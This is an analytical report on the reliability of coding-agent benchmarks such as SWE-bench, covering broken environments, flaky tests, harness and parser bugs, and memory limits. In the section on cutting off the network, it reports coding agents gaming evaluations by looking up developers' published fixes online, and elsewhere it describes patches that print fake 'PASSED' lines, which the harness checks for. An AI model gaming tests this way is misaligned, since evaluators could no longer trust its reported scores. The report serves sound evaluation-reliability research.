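Go repositories were the easiest to build, but Go tasks had the lowest solve rate. This is weak evidence, since the build and solve figures come from different repositories and each solve rate is based on only 60 tasks, all with environments that a builder had successfully built. Within one language, repositories that are easier to build could also have tasks that are easier to solve.

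The possible size of the effect is easy to calculate. If a builder keeps a share *k* of the usable candidates, the solve rate on the published tasks exceeds the rate on all of them by

(1 − *k*) × (solve rate on kept tasks − solve rate on lost tasks).

If a fifth of the tasks were kept and the solve rate on the lost tasks were 10 points lower, the published score would be 8 points too high for the whole pool. It would be 8 points too low if the lost tasks were easier by the same margin.

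Rankings are less sensitive to the missing tasks because they change only if some models' solve rates drop more than others' on those tasks. If the drop were 10 points for one model and 5 for another, the first model's measured lead would be 4 points too large.

The ranking of models can change from one language to another. In the SWE-rebench V2 tests, Claude Opus 4.5 was 8.9 points ahead of GLM 4.7 on Python but 2.2 points behind on Go. In a benchmark of only these two languages, Go would have to make up about 80% of the tasks for the two models to tie. When models are closer overall, a smaller change in the language mix can reverse their order. DeepSeek v3.2 led GPT 5.2 by 0.4 points across five languages, and raising the share of Scala tasks from 20% to about 37% would put GPT 5.2 ahead. Both calculations treat the measured rates as exact, but with 180 runs per language, a two-point gap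 is only about four runs.

A comparison of solve rates between the tasks a builder keeps and those it loses is missing. *RealSWE* (2026) includes such a comparison for a different filter, which selected 381 of 1,229 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro based on the information in their issue texts. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 53.9% of the selected tasks and 63.0% of the excluded ones, so the filter made the benchmark harder.

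That comparison was possible because the excluded tasks had working containers. Tasks whose builds failed have no container in which to run their tests. *EnvBench* (2025) collects difficult installations by leaving out repositories that simple scripts can configure, but it measures only whether the setup works, so it has no bug-fixing scores.

SWE-bench Pro offers a way around this, because its public instances already have working containers. Researchers could run an automatic builder on the same repositories and compare models' solve rates on the instances it builds with their rates on the rest. Running the builder with one attempt and then with ten would also show whether allowing more attempts changes the models' ranking. The results would still not cover projects that nobody has managed to fit into a single container.

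## Reference solutions that fail their own tests

Benchmark builders keep a task only if the reference patch passes its tests on their own machines. Months later, or in another data centre, the same patch may fail even though the image still loads without an error. If it fails on every run, no model can solve the task. If it fails only on some runs, a correct patch passes or fails by chance, and two equally good models can get different scores.

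In *Arctic-SWE* (2026), a report on training a coding agent, the reference patch did not make the fail-to-pass tests pass in 1,652 of about 21,100 automatically collected training tasks (8%). That count does not separate faulty containers from wrong test lists. Manually maintained benchmarks have lower failure rates, and their failures are easier to trace to a cause.

### Tests that need the network

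Some tests for Requests, a Python library for sending requests to web servers, need a server that responds. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026), which presents a way of running coding tasks without containers, reports that the instance `psf__requests-2317` failed with a connection error because the team's machines restricted outside access. The error did not occur on the team's Docker server, which had no such restriction. The team fixed other network errors by running its own copy of httpbin, a small web service for testing such libraries, but had to exclude this instance.

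Sphinx, a tool for writing software documentation, has the same problem. In *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) reran the patches from 1,929 archived SWE-bench Verified results six times each, in containers without network access. Nine results on two Sphinx instances changed because the required tests fetch an outside web address, which the original runs could reach.

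A test can also hang when the evaluator runs it offline, as one did in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026). The log would then show a timeout but nothing about the network.

Some instances need the network before any test starts. Several Go instances in SWE-bench Pro, for example, download their modules (libraries) during grading. Ding and colleagues ran the reference patches for 120 Pro instances three times each with the network off, and 113 passed every time. Of the other seven, four ran out of memory, two failed in every configuration the team tried, and one failed only because it could not download its modules.

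The two that always failed may need the network too, because the team's substitute for a connection supplied only Go modules. The sample left out instances already known to be broken and those that no agent had ever solved, so the true share of Pro instances with a failing reference patch is probably higher than three in 120.

### Libraries that do not match the code

An image can contain a library release that the project's old code never ran with. The instance `pydata__xarray-4687` comes from Xarray, a library for labelled arrays. One of its tests checks the class of an object from pint, a library for physical units. The test expected `pint.Quantity`, but *SWE-MiniSandbox* got `pint.registry.Quantity`, probably because it had installed a different version of pint. A correct fix to Xarray can't change that name, because pint sets it.

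The mismatched part can be the program that runs the tests. On `astropy__astropy-8872`, the same team got an error from pytest, a widely used Python test program, about a feature that pytest's developers were phasing out. A patch for a bug in Astropy, an astronomy library, would not normally address this problem.

Chen, Ma and Jiang had already found that instance using a different method. For *Beyond Final Code* (2026), they collected test logs from eight of the leading agents in January 2025, which each solved between 44.2% and 64.6% of SWE-bench Verified. All eight agents failed on three Astropy instances for the same reason.

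| Instance | What happened to all eight patches | Status when the study was submitted |
|---|---|---|
| `astropy-7606` | Every test passed, but the harness marked the instance unsolved | Fixed |
| `astropy-8707` | The tests could not be set up | Repair in progress |
| `astropy-8872` | The test program could not collect the tests | Repair in progress |

Bug difficulty does not explain the eight failures on one instance in these three cases. The logs show that in two cases the error occurred before the tests could check the patch, and in the third all the tests passed. SWE-bench's maintainers confirmed all three faults.

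Together the three instances lowered every agent's score on Verified by 0.6 percentage points. Evaluators differ in how they handle such instances. *Pdb or Not to Be* (2026), a comparison of debugging tools, keeps the known problem instances and counts them as failures, while Epoch AI leaves 16 instances out of its Verified runs.

### Dates and machines

Some tests pass only until a certain date. For example, a test might check that the program accepts a web certificate that expires on 1 January 2027. The test passes until then and fails afterwards, even in an unchanged image. Rerunning it on the day of the build can't reveal the problem. Setting the container's clock to the date of the original fix would keep the test passing.

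Other failures depend on the machine. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) reports that `astropy__astropy-6938` gave inconsistent results on some machines but not on others. The SWE-bench team could reproduce the problem, but Brown's team could not. The paper's preliminary explanation is that the Docker build did not pin library versions, so the two teams may have run different software under the same instance name.

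Ding and colleagues report a more recent case that nobody has explained. Seven patches for one Django instance had failed in the archive. They passed in all six reruns on the team's first machine but failed again on a second. An evaluator with only one of these machines would have seen a stable result.

Software can be missing from the image itself. One test in Teleport, a program that controls access to servers, needs SoftHSM, which imitates a hardware device for storing cryptographic keys. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), Dan, Da and colleagues report that one Pro image lacked SoftHSM, so the test program skipped the test and the harness scored the skip as a failure. They discarded the instance.

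### Flaky tests

Common causes of flaky tests include timing, random numbers, the order in which tests run, and outside servers. *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (2026) argues that the text of a test is often not enough to tell whether it is flaky, because the result also depends on the environment it runs in. The usual way to find flaky tests is therefore to run each test many times.

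In 2024, Brown and colleagues let a model attempt each SWE-bench Lite instance up to 250 times. They ran the tests repeatedly on the same patches and found inconsistent results on 34 of the 300 instances (11.3%). On 30 of these, even the reference patch sometimes failed. Django accounted for 25 of the 34 and Requests for four.

One of those four was `psf__requests-2317`, the instance that failed without a network connection in *SWE-MiniSandbox*. A test that depends on a sometimes slow or overloaded remote server would explain both results, since it would fail intermittently with a connection and every time without one.

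In at least two other instances, the model's patch caused the flakiness. These bugs involve Python sets, which have no fixed order. The reference patches sort the items before using them and pass reliably. Some of the model's patches did not, so they passed only when the items happened to come out in the expected order.

Flaky tests could therefore raise a score as well as lower it, especially in a study that counts an instance as solved if any of 250 attempts passes. A wrong patch with a 2% chance of passing by luck on each run has a 99.4% chance of passing at least once in 250 runs (1 − 0.98<sup>250</sup>).

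To reduce this problem, Brown and colleagues graded each patch on the flaky instances 11 times and took the majority result. If a correct patch passes 90% of the time, the majority is right in 99.97% of cases. If it passes 60% of the time, the majority is right in only 75%, and at 40% a correct patch is usually graded as failing. The team also reported results without the 34 flaky instances, which did not change the study's main conclusion that more attempts solve more issues.

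The 2024 figure is hard to reconcile with SWE-bench's June 2024 report, in which the reference patches passed consistently on all 300 Lite instances. Brown's team used SWE-bench's harness, so more repetitions or different machines most likely explain the difference.

Flakiness seems much rarer in newer images. Ding and colleagues reran 1,929 patches across 200 instances, and only two patches gave mixed results, both for `sphinx-10466`, even though half of the runs had very little processor time. The drop from 34 in 300 to one in 200 is only a rough comparison, because the two studies used different instances and all the patches in the newer one came from a single family of agents. It still suggests that random test failures are now a small source of error on Verified.

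Benchmark builders often run the reference patch three or five times to look for flaky tests. *SWE-sweep* (2026), a benchmark in which agents look for bugs and fix them, runs it ten times and drops a candidate if any hidden test fails even once. The table gives the chance that such a check catches a flaky instance, assuming independent runs.

| Chance that the reference patch fails in one run | Caught in 3 runs | Caught in 5 runs | Caught in 10 runs |
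|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 5% | 10% |
| 5% | 14% | 23% | 40% |
| 20% | 49% | 67% | 89% |

Even ten runs would not reveal most instances that fail one time in 20. But each such instance has little effect on the measured solve rate. If a benchmark of 500 instances contained ten of them, a model that fixed all ten correctly would lose half an instance on average, or 0.1 percentage points.

### Why timing benchmarks suffer more

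In some benchmarks, the agent's task is to make a program faster. Its patch must still pass the tests, but the score depends on running time, which varies far more between machines than test results do.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, replayed all 740 reference patches from three such benchmarks. They ran each patch three times on each of four types of Google Cloud machine, with Intel and AMD processors released between 2019 and 2025. They then applied each benchmark's original rule for accepting tasks.

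| Benchmark | Tasks | Could not be evaluated | Faster than the original code in all 12 replays | Met the benchmark's own rule in all 12 replays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | 4 | 91 | 39 |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | 2 | 48 | 11 |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 0 | 470 | 411 |

Six tasks (0.8%) could not be evaluated. The two from SWE-Perf lacked software in their Docker images. Of the four from GSO, one needed outside data that was no longer available, one could not decode an image file, one produced a result that did not match the original program's, and one used a processor instruction that not every machine supports. Three GSO tasks failed to complete on each of three machine types, and four failed on the older AMD type. The additional failure would fit an instruction that only the older AMD processor lacks.

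The reference patch worked in 734 of the 740 tasks, which would be a good result for a pass/fail benchmark. But only 461 of the 740 (62%) still met their own speedup rule. In the other 273, the patch's speed advantage was too small or too unsteady in at least one replay.

Unlike a test that checks whether 2 + 2 gives 4, a timing benchmark can give different results on a fast machine and a slow one. It passes or fails a patch by comparing its running time with a threshold, and running time varies with the processor, the contents of its cache and whatever else is using the memory. A patch close to the threshold can therefore pass on one run and fail on another.

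SWE-Perf was the most fragile because its reference patches barely changed the running time. The median change was −0.03%, while the typical variation between replays of the same task was 1.41 percentage points. GSO and SWE-fficiency varied more, by 3.81 and 2.41 points, but their median reference patches cut the running time by more than half. Chen, Sun and colleagues suggest that SWE-Perf is fragile partly because it times a project's existing unit tests, which developers wrote to check correctness and which may spend little time in the improved code.

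Most of GSO's tasks failed despite large speedups because its rule is strict. Each selected test must normally run at least 1.2 times as fast as before, and the study required this on every replay. A task that meets the rule 95% of the time would meet it in all 12 replays only 54% of the time (0.95<sup>12</sup>). The 39 tasks that passed therefore met a demanding standard, and many of the other 63 may still be useful on one fixed machine.

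### Cutting off the network

SWE-bench's issues come from public projects, so an agent with internet access can look up the developers' fixes. Epoch AI keeps its agents offline for this reason. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, an analysis from the coding company Cursor, Jain found that restricting internet access and hiding the repository history together lowered SWE-bench Pro scores by 14.1 points for one model and 20.7 points for another.

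These differences are far larger than a few network-dependent tests could cause. But an evaluator who disables network access everywhere also breaks those tests, so correct patches fail.

One solution is to set network access separately for the agent's phase and the grading phase. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan and colleagues let the agent's container reach only the server that runs the model. They restore full network access for grading because 32 of their 642 tasks (5%) download something during grading. Those tasks therefore still depend on outside servers, and a task will break if its download disappears.

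The other solution is to put everything the tests need into the image. This works if the builder can predict what they will need. But a builder usually starts from the reference patch, and another correct patch may need something else.

Ding and colleagues tested 11 Go instances from SWE-bench Pro, chosen because their reference patches change the project's modules. With the network off, eight of the reference patches failed. After the team stored the modules that each reference patch needs, all 11 passed. The team then tried 15 AI-written patches that had passed the official grading, but six failed because the modules they needed were missing.

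Three of those six were for Flipt, a program that lets developers switch software features on and off. Each had added a version of a library for comparing version numbers that the reference patch does not use. All six passed again once the team supplied the modules each patch required.

The problem is probably uncommon across the benchmark. All 59 accepted Go patches that the team could test in its random sample passed with the network off. With such a small sample, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 5%. Supplying each patch's own modules before grading looks like the fairest method, though it requires a controlled download step for every submission.

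### Broken environments and faulty tests

Replaying the reference patch catches most of the failures above. If the patch fails, the cause is the environment, the harness or the list of required tests, not the model's ability.

Replay results depend on the evaluator's own software as well as the benchmark's. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* replayed 50 reference patches, and 23 failed. This failure rate can't be generalized to SWE-bench because the study used its own evaluator, which could run only pytest, and Django and SymPy use other test programs. Seven of the failures had a different cause. The test names that pytest generated did not match the ones in SWE-bench's lists, which the study describes as a partly genuine and already known problem.

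Replaying the reference patch can't detect a test that is too strict. Suppose an issue asks for a bug fix and the hidden test calls a helper function that the developers happened to name `get_annotation`. The reference patch passes because it contains that function, but a patch that fixes the bug without it fails, even if the container works correctly.

This example is the instance `pylint-dev__pylint-4551`, from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. It appears in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), which describes an audit of 138 Verified instances that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each instance, and they found serious faults in the tests or issue text of at least 82 of them (59.4%).

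- **Narrow tests** (35.5% of the audited instances) require a particular way of writing the fix, as in the pylint example.
- **Wide tests** (18.8%) check for behaviour that the issue does not mention. In `sympy__sympy-18199`, the developers fixed three bugs at once. The tests cover all three, but the model gets the description of only one.
- **Other faults** make up the remaining 5.1%.

The 59.4% applies only to instances that were difficult for o3. Even if none of the other 362 had a fault, the 82 faulty instances would make up 16.4% of Verified. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that only 5–10% of the benchmark was faulty. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) inspected 40 instances that none of the top five submissions had solved and judged 14 invalid. OpenAI's figure deserves more weight because its audit examined more than three times as many instances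 and had more reviewers for each.

In February 2026 OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but it withdrew that advice in July in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter had flagged 286 of Pro's 731 public instances as possibly broken. AI agents under human supervision confirmed 200 as broken (27.4% of the 731), while software engineers, five to each instance, counted 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

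Some of these faults can make the benchmark easier. Besides strict tests, incomplete prompts and misleading prompts, the audit counted tests that check too little, so an unfinished fix can pass. The engineers classified this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents did so in 4.1%.

### How the two kinds of fault compare

*Arctic-SWE* removed tasks whose reference patches failed, then had a language model write a different correct fix for each remaining task where it could, and ran the tests on those fixes. If a correct fix failed, the tests were too strict. The model also decided which fixes were correct, so some of its verdicts may be wrong.

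Dan and colleagues reviewed all of SWE-bench Pro's public instances for their second version. They repaired or discarded 141 whose tests required something the instructions did not state, and 15 whose tests and instructions contradicted each other.

| Set of tasks | Even the reference patch fails | Tests or prompt can reject a correct fix |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | At least 3 of 500 (0.6%), from Chen, Ma and Jiang | At least 82 of 500 (16%), from OpenAI |
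| SWE-bench Pro | 3 of 120 (2.5%), from Ding and colleagues | 156 of 731 (21%), from Dan and colleagues |
| Training tasks in *Arctic-SWE* | 1,652 of about 21,100 (8%) | 17.6% of those that passed the first check |

In every row, faulty tests and prompts affect more instances than broken environments do, but the exact ratios are unreliable. The 0.6% counts only instances on which eight agents all failed for the same reason, and it includes `astropy-7606`, where the grading was at fault. The 21% may be too high because many of the repairs added a missing requirement to the instructions without evidence that a correct patch had ever failed.

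Dan and colleagues also list 247 instances under "verifier or environment defect", more than in any other category. Nearly all of these had problems in the grading scripts or test lists. The team discarded only three instances because the image itself prevented grading, although they had to add missing system files for five others.

A broken environment lowers measured solve rates more per instance than a strict test does. If the reference patch always fails, no model can pass the instance, whereas a model may still pass a strict test by writing its fix the way the developers did.

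Current models often pass tests that OpenAI considers faulty. Claude Opus 5 failed only 15 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 instances in Vals AI's ranking, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI considers faulty. Some of this success comes from memory, which makes strict tests more likely to distort rankings than containers that fail for every model. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 instances that OpenAI's reviewers thought almost impossible. In one of them, `django__django-14725`, the tests require a parameter named `edit_only` that the issue does not explicitly ask for, and the model mentioned in its reasoning that Django had added it around version 4.1.

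## Harness faults that are counted as model failures

Replaying the reference patch can show that something other than the model caused a failure, but not whether it was the container or the harness. On `astropy-7606`, for example, every test passed and the harness still marked the instance unsolved. A correct patch in a working image can also score zero because a download took too long or the tests never started.

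A fault can arise at each step of a run. The last column shows how SWE-bench's current code would record it.

| Step | Example of a fault | Recorded as |
|---|---|---|
| Download the image | The download exceeds a time limit | Error |
| Activate the environment | The script stops before the tests start | Not solved |
| Apply the patch | A failed first attempt leaves files half changed | Error |
| Run the tests | The test command cannot select the required tests | Not solved |
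| Read the log | The parser does not recognise a test's result | Not solved |
| Store the result | The harness returns an older result | Whatever the older result was |

### Five repairs to one harness

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MEMGYM*, measured what such faults can cost. MemGym tests how well agents keep track of information during long tasks, and part of it uses SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks in the SWE-bench format. To run the tasks from all 11 of SWE-Gym's repositories, the team had to fix five bugs in the SWE-bench harness:

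1. The harness allowed 60 seconds for downloading an image, but the images were 500 MB to 2 GB. Downloading 2 GB in that time takes a steady 33 MB per second. The team raised the limit to 600 seconds.
2. The cache setting deleted each downloaded image after its instance had run, so the next run had to download it again. The team switched to the setting that keeps every image.
3. On pandas instances, the script crashed while activating the conda environment. It had told Bash, the program that runs the commands, to stop at any undefined variable, and conda's activation code used some. The team lifted that rule during activation.
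4. Mypy, a type checker for Python, marks its test cases with `[case]`, and pytest's option for selecting tests by name cannot read that marker. The team wrote its own log parser for mypy.
5. The default parser could not read the test output of Pydantic, a data validation library. The team switched to another parser that the harness already had.

None of the five bugs is related to patch quality. Xu and colleagues report the bugs' combined effect on 500 instances for two older models.

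| | Solved before | Solved after | Change in solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 129 (25.8%) | 166 (33.2%) | +7.4 points |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 77 (15.4%) | 92 (18.4%) | +3.0 points |
| Gap between them | 52 (10.4 points) | 74 (14.8 points) | +4.4 points |

The faulty harness had hidden almost a third of Claude's lead over GPT-OSS. Both models ran into the same bugs, but a broken instance lowers a model's score only if the model would otherwise have solved it. Claude gained 37 instances from the repairs and GPT-OSS gained 15.

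When a harness wrongly fails correct patches, a stronger model usually loses more percentage points. If a harness failed a random fifth of all correct patches, every model's score would fall by a fifth, and so would the gap between any two models. The models' order would normally stay the same unless their scores were already close.

The bugs had hidden a larger share of Claude's final total (22%) than of GPT-OSS's (16%). Claude may have been relatively better at the affected projects, but with so few instances the difference could easily be chance. Xu and colleagues don't break the gain down by bug, so it's unclear from their figures whether the downloads or the parsers mattered more.

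The first two bugs are less likely in version 5, the newest SWE-bench harness. It waits up to 30 minutes for Docker by default, and after each instance it removes the container but keeps the image. Its test scripts still set Bash to exit when it reaches an undefined variable, so the third bug could recur in any environment whose activation code uses one.

MemGym also encountered a fault in the agent's phase. Some of its agents summarise earlier parts of the conversation to save space. If the summary drops the model's request to run a command but keeps the command's output, Amazon's Bedrock service, which ran some of the models, rejects the conversation as invalid. According to Xu and colleagues, these rejections appear as task scores of zero rather than as diagnosable errors. Their software now removes any output left without its request.

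### Patches that do not apply

SWE-bench's harness can use four commands to apply a patch, and they differ in how strictly the surrounding code must match. One of them can change some files before it fails. If the harness didn't reset those files between attempts, every later command would fail too, and a patch that the fourth command could have applied would end as an error.

Conversely, all four commands can report failure even though the patch is fully in place. The harness therefore finally checks whether it could undo the patch, and if it could, the run continues.

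SWE-bench's separate code for running evaluations on Modal, a cloud service, lacks some of these safeguards. It tries only two commands, with no reset and no final check. A patch with slightly mismatched context could therefore be graded on one system and end as an error on the other.

Anthropic also found related faults when it ran an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified. In some failed tasks, the model had behaved correctly, but the environment was not set up properly or the setup had applied install patches twice. A patch usually fails the second time because the lines it should replace are already gone. Anthropic did not report how many tasks were affected, so the effect on the model's 49% score is unknown.

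### Parsers that misread the log

Test programs print their results in many formats, so version 5 of the harness has 57 log parsers, some of which share the same code. Maven, a build tool for Java, doesn't print the names of tests that pass, so the harness has to run each test separately and look for a message that the whole build succeeded. A comment in the Django parser calls part of it "very brittle".

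*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) examined what these parsers miss. In `django__django-13710`, one test's result spans two lines of the log. The first gives the test's name, `test_immutable_content_type`, and the second gives a description, "Regression for #9362", followed by "ok". The parser took the text before "ok" on the same line, so it recorded the description as the test's name.

The same parser helped produce the benchmark's lists of required tests, so the lists contain these errors too. The pass-to-pass list of `django__django-15278` has 55 wrongly parsed entries, including "Tests altering of the primary key."

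A wrong test name does no harm as long as the same text appears in every log. But two tests with the same description share one entry, and the later result overwrites the earlier one. The lists of tests used for scoring omit any test the parser missed when they were made, so a patch can break that test without penalty.

Yu and colleagues wrote a better parser, corrected the lists and regraded patches that coding agents had submitted to SWE-bench's leaderboards. Separately, they used GPT-4o to write extra tests for instances whose original tests were too weak. Two of the researchers reviewed each case where a submitted patch and the reference patch behaved differently.

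| | SWE-bench Lite | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| **Parser** | | |
| Instances whose test lists changed | 164 of 300 | 271 of 500 |
| Patches wrongly marked as passing | 64 | 79 |
| **Weak tests** | | |
| Instances that needed more tests | 23 of 300 | 26 of 500 |
| Patches wrongly marked as passing | 170 | 92 |
| **Both corrections together** | | |
| Patches wrongly marked as passing | 176 | 169 |
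| Leaderboard ranks that changed | 18 of 44 | 11 of 45 |

Only the parser results concern the harness, since weak tests would let wrong patches pass even if the harness worked perfectly. In `mwaskom__seaborn-3010`, for example, a curve-fitting function must handle missing data. The original test covers only rows where both coordinates are missing, so a patch passed even though it raised an error when just one was missing.

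If the combined totals count each patch once, the two corrections found 58 of the same patches on Lite but only two on Verified. The parser correction alone was therefore responsible for only six of the 176 corrected verdicts on Lite, compared with 77 of the 169 on Verified.

More than half of the instances had errors in their test lists, but the effect on scores was much smaller. The 79 patches on Verified were spread over 45 agents, an average of about 0.35 percentage points per agent. Combined with the weak tests, that was still enough to change the ranking near the top of the leaderboard. Amazon's Q Developer agent had led with 55.0% in December 2024, ahead of the agent devlo with 54.2%. Q Developer lost seven patches and devlo lost three, which left both at 53.6%.

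The rank changes come from both corrections together, so they don't show how many agents would have moved because of the parser correction alone. The study also regraded only patches that had originally passed, so it could find scores that were too high but not correct patches that the parser had wrongly marked as failed.

The problem persists in version 5 of the harness, where the Django parser takes the text before "ok" as the name of the test.

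### Missing results that count as passes

The parser errors that Yu and colleagues found made scores too high, while the SWE-Gym bugs made them too low. Comments in SWE-bench's code describe several more faults that can raise a score.

For six JavaScript projects, including Chart.js and ESLint, the harness checks only for failures, so a required test counts as passed unless the log lists it as failed. This works when the tests run normally. But if the browser that should run them never opens, the log contains no failures, and a wrong patch would count as a complete success. The current code prevents this by rejecting a log without results unless it contains some sign that the tests ran.

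Skipped fail-to-pass tests count as failures for a similar reason. Otherwise, if a patch caused all of these tests to be skipped, there would be no recorded failures and the task would count as solved.

A patch can also print lines that look like test results, including the word "PASSED". To catch this, the harness compares the log with the test command's exit status, a number that indicates success or failure. If the status indicates failure but the log shows no failed test, the harness rejects the run. This check could occasionally reject a correct patch, because a test command can exit with a failure status for reasons unrelated to the tests.

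The harness may also pass incorrect patches even when the log is accurate. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three systems on SWE-bench Verified, which found that an average of 7.8% of the patches that passed were incorrect because of a flaw in how the benchmark validates patches.

### How the harness records each outcome

After the last instance, the harness sorts every instance in the benchmark into one of five groups.

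| Outcome | What happened | Value in the full-set score |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | All required tests passed | 1 |
| Unresolved | Grading finished, but the instance did not pass | 0 |
| Error | No readable verdict, for example because the image was missing, the patch did not apply or the tests ran out of time | 0 |
| Empty patch | The submission contained no changes | 0 |
| Incomplete | There was no submission for this instance | 0 |

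Four of the five outcomes count as zero, and either the model or its environment can cause each of them. An empty patch may mean that the model gave up, or that the agent's container crashed before the scaffold could save any work. The harness does not start a grading container for an empty patch, so the grading logs don't show which happened, and the evaluator has to check the agent's record of the run.

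A reproducible verdict can still be wrong, because a parser that misreads a test's name will misread it every time. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) describes SWE-bench's official evaluation service as fully reproducible, which does not rule out this kind of error.

Version 5 tries to identify some of the failures that aren't the model's fault. It searches the logs of failed instances for telltale phrases and sorts the matches into two groups:

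- Likely infrastructure failures include a browser that did not launch, a missing display, exhausted memory, an unreachable Docker service and a failed network lookup.
- Ambiguous failures include a missing module, a test run that found no tests and a timeout. A broken image can cause any of these, but so can a bad patch.

The labels don't affect the score. A flagged instance is still recorded as unresolved or as an error, and the total number of instances stays the same. This prevents an evaluator from automatically raising a score by discarding failures, but known infrastructure faults still count against the model.

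The search can find only faults that leave one of the expected phrases in the log. It would probably miss the pandas crash in SWE-Gym, because the list has no phrase for an undefined variable. It would also miss a misread test name, which leaves no error message. The search can also raise false alarms, because a test for a networking library might deliberately look up an address that doesn't exist and print the same message as a broken connection.

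The labels are therefore a good place to start an investigation, but they aren't a reliable count of environment failures. The harness may have malfunctioned even if no instances were flagged.

### Old results under a reused name

The user chooses a name for each evaluation run. SWE-bench warns that the harness stores results only by run name and instance. If someone submits a new patch for the same instance under the same run name, the harness returns the old result without testing the new patch.

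Version 5 also keeps a separate folder for each model name, so one model's results aren't reused for a model with a different name. Earlier results can still be reused when an evaluator changes the prompt or the scaffold and runs the same model again. The new score can then be too high or too low, depending on how the earlier patches did.

Reusing a run name can also hide a repair. Suppose an evaluator discovers the pandas activation crash, fixes the script and repeats the command. The harness reruns instances that ended in an error, because it saved no verdict for them. But it saved a verdict of "not solved" for the pandas instances when it found no test results in their logs, so it returns that verdict again and the repair appears to have had no effect. Using a new run name avoids the problem.

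When the tests ran properly and only the parser was wrong, as with Pydantic, regrading the saved logs fixes the result without a new test run. Regrading can't fix the pandas crash, because those tests never ran.

When regrading, the harness takes the list of required tests and the choice of parser from the dataset, because the logs contain neither. According to a comment in the code, a user who named the wrong dataset would get wrong results without any warning, so version 5 saves the dataset's name with each run.

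## Memory limits, container kills and run-to-run variation

If an agent exceeds its container's memory limit, even for a second or two, the container can crash halfway through the task and may leave no patch to grade. After a log-parsing error, by contrast, the patch still exists and an evaluator can grade it again. Container crashes depend on the evaluator's machines and settings as well as the model, so the same model can score differently in two data centres.

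### Guaranteed memory and the kill limit

Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers on many machines, has two settings for each resource. According to Kubernetes' *Resource Management for Pods and Containers*, the *request* is the amount the system reserves for a container, and the *limit* is the most the container may use. A container with a 2 GB memory request and a 6 GB limit can use up to 4 GB more than its request if the machine has memory to spare.

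A container that reaches its processor limit only slows down, because it has to wait for more processor time. If it exceeds its memory limit, the Linux kernel can kill one of its processes (an out-of-memory kill). If that is the container's main process, the whole container stops.

Benchmarks often specify one memory figure per task. Setting only the Kubernetes memory request to this figure guarantees the agent that much memory. If the limit is set to the same figure, any brief spike above it can end the run. Evaluators can do this by accident, because Kubernetes normally copies the limit into the request if they set only a limit.

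Coding agents are especially exposed to this problem because their memory use is uneven. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured memory use every second during 144 runs of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, on tasks from SWE-rebench. The tool itself needed about 185 MB. Test suites and package installations pushed the total to between 500 MB and 2 GB, typically for one or two seconds. In the most extreme run, on the medical imaging library pydicom, memory use averaged 264 MB but peaked at 4,060 MB, so even a limit of 1,000 MB, nearly four times the average, would have been far too low.

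Memory can also build up during a run. Most agents repeated the same tests several times, and in the worst case 502 MB from earlier attempts was never released. A limit high enough for the first round of tests may therefore be too low for later ones.

Linux also has a soft memory limit, which slows a program down instead of killing it. On a system with 1,100 MB of memory, Zheng and colleagues replayed the recorded memory use of three agents that together needed about 1,233 MB. Without protection, the kernel killed one of the three. When the team's software slowed the two less important agents, all three finished. The test used recordings, so it doesn't show how the delays would affect live agents.

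### Anthropic's experiment

The main evidence on how these limits affect scores comes from Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026). Most of it concerns Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks for agents, such as compiling a large program or fitting a statistical model. Each task comes with a recommended amount of memory and processor power.

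Anthropic noticed that its scores did not match the benchmark's official leaderboard and that up to 6% of tasks were failing from container errors. Its Kubernetes cluster set both the request and the limit to each task's recommended resources. The leaderboard ran on a different provider's system, which let containers briefly exceed their allocation.

The company then ran the benchmark under six resource settings, from this strict one to no cap at all, with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks each time. It gives these figures for three of the settings:

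| Resources | Runs with infrastructure errors | Score compared with the strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly as specified | 5.8% | – |
| Up to three times as much | 2.1% | No clear difference (p = 0.40) |
| No cap | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

A p-value of 0.40 means that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 40% of the time. The fall in errors from 5.8% to 2.1% was much clearer (p < 0.001).

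Fewer crashes did not clearly raise the score at first because, according to Anthropic, most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. In those runs, the agent had run out of memory while exploring an approach that was not leading to a solution, so more memory only made the runs last longer.

The published figures don't fully settle whether the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Between the strict setting and three times the resources, errors fell by 3.7 points and the score rose by roughly 2. If half of the runs that no longer crashed had succeeded, the score would have risen by about 1.9 points, close to the observed rise. But the experiment was too noisy to distinguish a rise of that size from no rise. Anthropic says it saw crashed runs that were already likely to fail, but doesn't report how many.

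There is stronger evidence that extra memory made the tasks easier at the higher settings. Between three times the resources and no cap, errors fell by only 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4. Even if every run that no longer crashed had succeeded, more than half of the gain must have come from runs that had not crashed at the lower setting. Without the cap, those agents could install large libraries, start expensive processes and run memory-hungry tests. In some of the earlier runs, the memory limit may have killed a single command rather than the whole container, and the agent may have continued with a worse approach.

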